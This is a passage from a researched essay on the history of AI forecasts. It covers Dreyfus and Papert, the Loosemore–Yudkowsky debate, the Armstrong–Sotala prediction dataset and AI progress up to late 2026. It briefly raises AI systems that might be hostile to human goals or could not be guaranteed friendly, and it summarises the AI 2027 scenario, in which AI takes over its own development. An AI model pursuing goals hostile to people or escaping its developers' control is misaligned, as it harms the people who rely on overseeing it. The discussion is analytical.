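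Papert also checked some of the arithmetic. Dreyfus had explained the success of draughts programs by saying that a computer could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. With about seven legal moves in each position, that would require

7^20 ≈ 8 × 10^16 sequences,

which would take some 2,500 years at a million a second. Draughts programs therefore had to be selective or look much less far ahead, as chess programs did, and the sharp line Dreyfus had drawn between the two games was a difference of degree.

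Papert answered the argument about context with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be worked out before the other, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Things that depend on each other can therefore be solved together, which refutes Dreyfus's claim that such circular dependence is hopeless in principle. The example does not show how to do the same for an English sentence, and Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem.

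Papert's best objection was about size. The programs of the 1960s might have failed because the tasks were too much for their computers, but Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a million times the capacity would do better. Papert thought that intelligence came from having a great deal of knowledge and operations for using it, so an intelligent program would have to be very large. He found it perverse to draw deep conclusions from the failures of small programs, which had taken less effort than writing a new programming language. By the same reasoning, though, the small successes that Simon had relied on were also weak evidence of how far away human-level AI was.

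Papert listed four kinds of barrier to a project: things no finite machine can do, things nobody yet knows how to do, things nobody will pay for, and a shortage of able people. Dreyfus tended to assume the first. For example, he had contrasted the failure to build a print reader with the success of the moon programme. Papert pointed out that the moon programme had about 10,000 times the research budget. A print reader also had to be cheaper than a typist. By 1968 customers could choose from several dozen models of print reader.

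Papert was less convincing when he compared AI with aviation. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers specialised in problems such as metals and could not have built an aeroplane alone. He argued that an outsider might mistake this specialisation for stagnation. But researchers pursuing a mistaken approach can specialise too, as alchemists did.

### How long Dreyfus was right

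Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged Dreyfus remarkably prescient because he had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade and had understood why computers would struggle with ambiguity. They thought his main fault was pushing his claims too far. By 2014, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of wordplay.

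Dreyfus's accuracy varied a good deal by task. Armstrong and colleagues credited him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, which is generous given that a computer beat him. He was right that no computer would be world chess champion by 1967, since that took another thirty years. His pessimism about print readers was out of date within a few years, but he was right about translation for decades and about everyday language for even longer. Computers did not handle everyday language with anything like human flexibility until the 2020s.

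The chess result shows where Dreyfus's reasoning failed. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by sheer speed of search, without learning to zero in on anything as a person does. Dreyfus had given good evidence that programs lacked the human method, but to set a limit on what they could achieve, he also had to show that no other method would work.

Armstrong and colleagues thought readers in 1965 still had sensible reasons to doubt him. He was an outsider with no relevant expertise, he contradicted the experts, and his claims rested mainly on his own judgement. But they suggested that AI researchers should at least have become less certain, and watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

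### Loosemore and the circles of Ptolemy

Dreyfus made a third comparison in passing, to epicycles. In Ptolemy's second-century astronomy, each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. An astronomer can match almost any observed path by adding more circles, so "adding epicycles" now means patching a theory that should be replaced. Dreyfus applied the phrase to Newell and Simon. When a person solving a logic problem went back to correct an earlier step, which their program could not do, they proposed giving the program a little hindsight. Dreyfus thought they should have asked whether people were searching for solutions in the program's way.

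Forty years later Richard Loosemore, who worked on AI and cognitive science, built an argument around the comparison on the SL4 mailing list. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who based his theory of intelligence on Bayesian probability, a set of rules for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. In *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, Loosemore (2005) argued that a mind is probably a complex system, meaning one with many simple parts that interact and adapt, and whose overall behaviour is orderly but apparently can't be derived from the rules the parts follow.

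His example was the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. A row of three live cells is easy to follow. The two end cells die because each has only one live neighbour, and the cells directly above and below the middle one come alive. The row becomes a column, and at the next step it becomes a row again.

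Larger patterns are much harder to predict. One five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears one square further along a diagonal after four steps, though none of the rules describes movement. Another five-cell pattern grows and changes for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Loosemore thought nobody would ever find a formula for deriving all the regular forms from the rules. Mathematicians have proved something similar, that no procedure can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

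Loosemore inferred that designers cannot start from the behaviour they want and work back to the rules for the parts. A mind that reasons well may follow Bayes's rules on the whole even if its parts do not. He expected a program with Bayesian parts to do well on knowledge its programmers had carefully prepared, but to fail as it learned from the world. Flat tiles, similarly, fit a gently curved floor only over a small area. He later imagined a mind that is 99 per cent tidy and comprehensible, with 1 per cent of apparently pointless disorder on which everything depends. An engineer who built only the tidy part could not work out what was missing, because the missing mechanism would look nothing like its effect.

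Yudkowsky had offered to explain how an ideal Bayesian reasoner with infinite computing power would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence. Loosemore answered that a Ptolemaic astronomer could have made the same offer, given an infinite number of epicycles. Yudkowsky objected that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. If planets moved in ellipses that were too hard to calculate, astronomers might have to approximate them with epicycles, but they would do it better if they knew about the ellipses. He saw Bayesian theory as the ellipse and any practical program as an approximation to it.

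Loosemore was right that the offer proved little, since reproducing a result is no test of a theory that can reproduce anything. But Yudkowsky had already said that he used Bayesian theory to measure how well a mind works, comparing this to knowing how to measure lift before building an aeroplane. Such a measure can be correct without containing a design, so Loosemore's objection is much stronger against someone who mistakes the measure for a design.

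### Choosing what to build

Yudkowsky had remarked in 2002 that people can understand only a tiny subset of possible systems, which is close to Loosemore's premise. Engineers can still choose to build from that subset. In the Game of Life, for example, nobody can predict what an arbitrary pattern will do, but enthusiasts have built working computers out of gliders and other patterns whose behaviour they knew.

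Michael Wilson, who was working on AI designs with the Singularity Institute's aims in mind, took this position in September 2005. He wanted an AI's goals to stay within fixed limits, and hoped to ensure this by restricting how its components could interact. He did not need to predict everything it would do or think. He admitted that he had no demonstration yet, and that people might produce AI through emergence, meaning unplanned behaviour arising from the interaction of the parts, "given enough brute force, neuroscience and/or luck". He thought this would be a "really bad idea", because the result would probably be hostile to human goals.

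Loosemore's critics also complained that he had not named a definite obstacle. Yudkowsky asked for one piece of technical understanding from the field that would help anyone make better guesses about specific outcomes, and Wilson said that nobody had supplied any. Wilson quotes Goertzel's definition of emergence as unpredictable when people could in principle predict the whole from its parts but would need an impractical amount of computation. Chalmers's definition of weak emergence in *Varieties of Emergence* similarly covers facts about the whole that are unexpected given the principles governing the parts. On either definition, calling intelligence emergent means that it would surprise someone who knew only the rules, but a builder might still produce it by trial and error. Goertzel made the related point that he was trying to engineer a system, not to understand a natural one.

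In a postscript in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) agreed that a Bayesian AI might turn out not to be complex, though he saw overwhelming signs that it would be. He said there were other ways to build AGI but refused to discuss them until people understood his objection. He challenged Yudkowsky to show him a Bayesian program that formed new abstract concepts from experience. The request was reasonable, but Loosemore had no working program either, so neither could settle the matter with results.

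### Alchemists and early chemists

Someone watching a hopeless alchemist and an early chemist at work would have struggled to tell them apart, because they used much the same equipment and some people were both. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of chemistry, spent years on alchemy, and Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 while trying to extract gold from urine.

Dreyfus's own test was to look at the results. After centuries of work, the alchemists had many beautifully coloured solutions but "not a speck of gold". This test works for alchemy, where partial success would have been visible, but it would not have helped the man in the tree, who does get closer to the moon with every branch he climbs. To see his mistake, he has to know that the moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, some 13 million times the height of a 30-metre tree, and nobody in 1965 had a comparable figure for AI.

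A better test is whether a method keeps producing gains when people put much more into it. A climber can get no higher than the top of the tree, whereas a rocket goes higher with more fuel. Papert's question about a computer a million times larger was such a test, but nobody could run it at the time. When computers became that much faster, searching through moves took chess programs to the world championship. Decades of adding hand-written rules to Cyc produced no comparable gain. These approaches fared so differently that a single verdict on "AI" in 1965 would have been wrong about one of them.

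Counting a theory's patches is a less reliable test than the epicycle analogy suggests. Loosemore himself quoted an astronomy textbook which explains that Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, also needed epicycles and ended up with at least as many circles as his rivals. Anyone who rejected his system for adding epicycles would have rejected the better theory. No observation of the time favoured his system. Good evidence against Ptolemy's arrangement came in 1610, 67 years after Copernicus published his book, when Galileo used the newly invented telescope to see that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's.

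### What language models imply

Language models run on digital computers and handle riddles, translation and ambiguous sentences, which Dreyfus had said such computers could not do. He had granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but dismissed the idea because nobody knew the brain's equations and solving them would take far too long. His argument left out the less demanding option of simulating a network of much cruder units and training it. The models also handle context in a way that roughly resembles Papert's equations. They adjust their representation of each word in light of the others, layer after layer, without having to settle one word before starting on the next.

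But Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he had examined. Newell and Simon's problem solvers contributed little to language models, so the tree-climbing analogy was fair to their work as far as everyday language is concerned. He also quoted Shannon's hope for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", with parts that have no simple, easily described function. A large neural network fits that description well, except that it is a program running on an ordinary digital machine.

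Papert was no better at predicting which approach would work. In the same reply he made fun of romantics who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or "merely unintelligible". Developers now start with a network of random numbers and train it into something they only partly understand. In 1968 the people working on such networks had less to show than Newell and Simon, and an observer would probably have called the network researchers the alchemists.

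The models support Loosemore's main claim fairly well, since nobody could have derived a finished model's abilities from the procedure that trains it. He was too pessimistic, though, about what builders could do in that situation. He thought they would have to stay very close to the design of the human mind or search through a practically endless number of mechanisms. Training does search an enormous space, but each error guides the next change. Wilson's concession about brute force turned out to be more accurate.

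Loosemore also warned that if working AIs are complex systems, nobody can absolutely guarantee that they will be friendly. No developer has been able to give such a guarantee for a language model. Wilson might reply that this is why he wanted a different, predictable design, but nobody has yet built an AI of that kind that is about as capable as a language model.

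## How the forecasts compare with what happened

Dreyfus tried to discredit AI forecasts by finding flaws in the research behind them. By 2012 people had published enough forecasts to study as a group. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used 257 predictions from the 1950s onward. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature. Most were undated arguments, plans or warnings, and only 95 included a date for the arrival of human-level AI.

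Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, so McCarthy's "five to 500 years" became 252 years, and he took the median answer when a survey covered several experts. He did not adjust dates given for superintelligence or for machines slightly below human level. Using single years made the forecasts comparable but discarded any sign of how sure the forecasters were.

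### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala tested two old jokes about AI forecasters. One is a variant of Platt's rule, which says that forecasters always put AI about thirty years away. The variant says twenty years, which is late enough that nobody will check the forecast until the forecaster has retired. The data gave this some support, since 34 of the 95 predicted dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made.

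The other joke, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around that death, about 17 per cent would fall in that range, so they hardly cluster there. If people fitted their forecasts to their lifespans, older people would predict shorter waits. But in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection, the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017).

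*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the study's most striking finding, that experts' forecasts looked like everyone else's, came from a misread spreadsheet. Of the 62 forecasts the study counted as expert, 34 per cent predicted human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, compared with 39 per cent of the other 33. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. The 62 were apparently the entries marked "expert authority", a label for forecasts that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An expert who gave reasons was therefore counted as a non-expert, and Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups.

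Armstrong then sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's occupation, and the groups did differ.

| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These differences don't show who was right, because AGI researchers may have expected AI soon because they understood it better, or they may have chosen the work because they expected it to succeed soon. AI Impacts (2015) took the second possibility seriously and thought such biases could shift forecasts by decades.

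Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that experts were still poor at predicting when AI would arrive. His reasons were that they disagreed widely, many of their past predictions had failed, and they worked on a problem that gave them no feedback. The disagreement is the best of these arguments, because when experts' predictions are often fifty years apart, many must be badly wrong whenever AI arrives.

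The study also compared recent forecasts with 15 that had already failed, and found that in both groups the predicted dates clustered about the same number of years after the forecast was made. This is weaker evidence against the recent forecasts than it looks, because a forecast can fail only after its date has passed, so the failures could not include many long-range ones. A correct forecast could also put AI twenty years away, so the distance alone doesn't show that a forecast is wrong.

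AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and added a few forecasts that were missing from the collection. The median date of the resulting 65 forecasts was still 2030, but it was 2037 when AI Impacts used its own interpretation of what people had said.

### Whether the famous failures were typical

Muehlhauser concluded that the hype about human-level AI came mostly between 1956 and 1973. He looked into the history because he had met the view that AI's record of hype was a reason to discount current forecasts. People often cite Simon and Minsky as evidence that AI researchers always promise too much. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One of them helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure its customers' orders and saved it an estimated $40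 million a year. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

Simon's and Minsky's forecasts may not have been typical of their field, even in the 1960s. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and doubters had less reason than enthusiasts to publish theirs. The earliest survey that Muehlhauser found dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27 per cent expected a machine with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32 per cent in twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent in more than fifty. No such machine existed in 1992 or in 2022, so the largest group was right. But researchers had already been through several years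 of disappointments by 1972, and the survey doesn't show what they would have answered in 1960.

AI Impacts found some evidence that early forecasters were unusually optimistic. All six pre-1980 forecasts in its collection predicted a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)^6, or 1.6 per cent. This calculation assumes that the six are a fair sample, which they may not be, because bold forecasts are more likely to be remembered.

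By 2009 even enthusiasts were giving later dates. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for AGI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median dates by which they gave a machine a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of passing a Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. When some respondents asked which version of the test to assume, the interviewers suggested an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery. The respondents disagreed about whether a machine would pass the test before or after doing Nobel-quality science. The sample was small and nearly everyone in it was committed to the field, so the survey gives some indication of what AGI researchers thought but little of what anyone else did.

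Some of the respondents' other answers look worse now than the dates they forecast. They moved those dates by only a few years when asked to imagine $100 billion of extra funding (or $1 billion, on forms with a typing error). A strong majority also expected the crucial contribution to come from designs that combine several methods, as Ben Goertzel's own design did, rather than from a single technique. Most of the progress since then has come from one technique, large neural networks, and from spending far more than $100 billion on it.

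### What AI could do by December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A computer has checked every step. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several mathematical results from the same ten days, some of which a sixteen-year-old produced with AI. It also notes that people still choose the problems, suggest the initial strategies and interpret the results.

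AI has also become very good at programming. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they are reliable only on shorter tasks. METR measures the length of task that a model can complete four times out of five, and the best models reached three hours only in April 2026.

Ordinary office work has turned out to be harder for AI models in some ways than proving famous theorems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important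 findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives reasons why benchmarks make AI look more capable than it is at real jobs. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for them. Formal proofs are among the easiest things to grade because a computer can check them. No existing program can do the same for a research plan, so a model gets much less feedback when its plan is bad.

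Epoch's results are good evidence that human-level AI had not arrived by November 2026, but that judgment depends on which person the machine has to match. Most people could not do Epoch's work to Epoch's standard either, and hardly anyone could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Someone who lets AI's strengths offset its weaknesses may conclude that it has reached the human level, but someone who counts only the weaknesses will not.

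People also disagree about how soon the gaps will close. On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He means a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which is an easier standard than matching experts in every field. Rising benchmark scores are a reason to expect it soon, but a weaker one than they seem, because the remaining weaknesses are mostly in work that benchmarks measure badly. If Minimal AGI does arrive before 2028, the median of 2030 in the old collection of forecasts will prove nearly correct, even though most of the individual dates were far off.

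### The early forecasts and their outcomes

Some early forecasters predicted a date for the Singularity instead of human-level AI. The Kurzweil Library's *The Future of Machine Intelligence* (2009) reported that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher, had predicted 2040 at the AGI-09 conference, while Kurzweil predicted 2045. AI Impacts summarises an article in which Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, said the Singularity would not come by 2045. By December 2026 the main forecasts had fared as follows.

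| Author and year | Quantity estimated | Figure | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Year when a machine passes as human 30% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 | Missed; language models did it in the 2020s |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Year of a computer chess champion | By 1967 | Missed by 30 years |
| Simon, 1960 | Year when machines can do any work a man can | By 1980 | Missed |
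| Good, 1962 | Year and cost of a machine as intelligent as a baby Newton | 1978; about $500 million | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | Date of an ultraintelligent machine | Before 2001 | Missed |
| Minsky, 1967 | Time until AI is "substantially solved" | A generation | Missed |
| McCarthy, 1977 | Time until human-level AI | 5 to 500 years | Open until 2477 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | Price of hardware equal to a brain | $10,000 in 2025 | Close, by Moravec's figure for the brain |
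| Lenat, 1985 | Time until Cyc can learn mostly by reading | About ten years | Funded, but missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Year when a $10,000 computer does 10^13 operations a second | 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2020 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Year when a supercomputer does 10^14 operations a second | 2004 to 2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Moravec, 1999 | Year when robots start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | Open |
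| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Target date for the Singularity | By 2010 | Plan dropped within months |
| Yudkowsky, about 2000 | Cost of a reasonable chance of the Singularity by 2005 | $100 million a year | Never funded |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Expected year of the Singularity | About 2008, perhaps as late as 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Years of human-level AI and the Singularity | 2029; about 2045 | Open |
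| Schmidhuber, 2009 | Year of the Singularity | 2040 | Open |
| Goertzel, 2010 | Cost and time of an "AGI toddler" | $25 million; five years | Never fully funded |
| Allen, 2011 | Whether the Singularity comes by 2045 | No | Open |

The forecasts that came true were about the speed or price of computers, which followed a trend that people had measured for decades. Nearly all the missed dates were for things that a machine would do, which followed no such trend. Simon and Newell also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem by 1967. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, a lesser open problem, in 1996, 29 years after their deadline.

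Goertzel's plan was never funded, so it didn't fail in the way Simon's forecast did. He said what he could do with $25 million, and the lack of an AGI toddler in 2015 doesn't show whether he could have done it. Lenat did get funding and kept to his schedule for writing rules, but his program still couldn't teach itself. His case is a reason to doubt unfunded plans that depend on a similar leap at the end.

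Forecasts that are still open differ greatly in how late human-level AI could arrive without proving them wrong. Kurzweil's date is three years away, while McCarthy's range extends for another four and a half centuries. Kenneth Stanley, an AI researcher, allowed even longer, guessing between 20 and 2,000 years in a set of answers that the World Economic Forum (2018) published. In the same set, Goertzel named an exact day, 8 December 2026, because it would be his sixtieth birthday and he wanted "a great birthday party".

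### Why recent forecasters were too slow

The dates that have failed so far were all too early, because no date can be shown to be too late until human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, Moravec's date of 2050 will have been twenty years too late. A list of failed dates compiled before human-level AI arrives therefore makes forecasters as a group look more optimistic than they were.

Forecasts of things people can already measure may be too high or too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compared 18 months of such forecasts, including his own, with the results.

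| Quantity | Whose forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task completed four times out of five | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

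On both tests, Todd had been more optimistic than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among those who most underestimated the pace of progress, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

Mathematics produced the largest error. In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He counts OpenAI's solution in September 2026 as the first, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem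 whose solution nobody could predict the date of, because it depended on insight instead of steady work. They were right about that, but they also took the problem's age as a hint that a proof was not close.

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2 to 4 per cent on a test has doubled its score, and the same amount of progress later takes it from 10 to about 20 per cent, not to 12.

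Forecasters may also have overcorrected for the mistakes of Simon and Minsky. AI researchers had been far too optimistic in the 1960s, and experts choose fields they have hopes for, so there were good reasons to predict later dates. In 2025, that correction would have made most forecasts of test scores worse. By then, researchers had begun to predict earlier dates. The median date for human-level AI in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

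The errors changed direction partly because the forecasts were about different things. Simon predicted that machines would be able to do everything people can within twenty years, while Todd's forecasters mostly predicted test scores and sales a year or two ahead. Their forecasts were not all too slow. Most of them expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by 2026, and Todd agrees that it has had little. His results also cover a single period of unusually rapid progress. When progress speeds up, nearly everyone's forecasts are too slow at once, so a dozen errors in the same direction are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence that forecasters are biased.

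Some recent forecasters did expect faster progress than has occurred. In 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. In 1960 Simon allowed twenty years for a goal that has still not been reached after 66, so progress towards it has run at less than a third of the pace he expected. The comparison favours *AI 2027*, whose predictions have been tested for less than two years.
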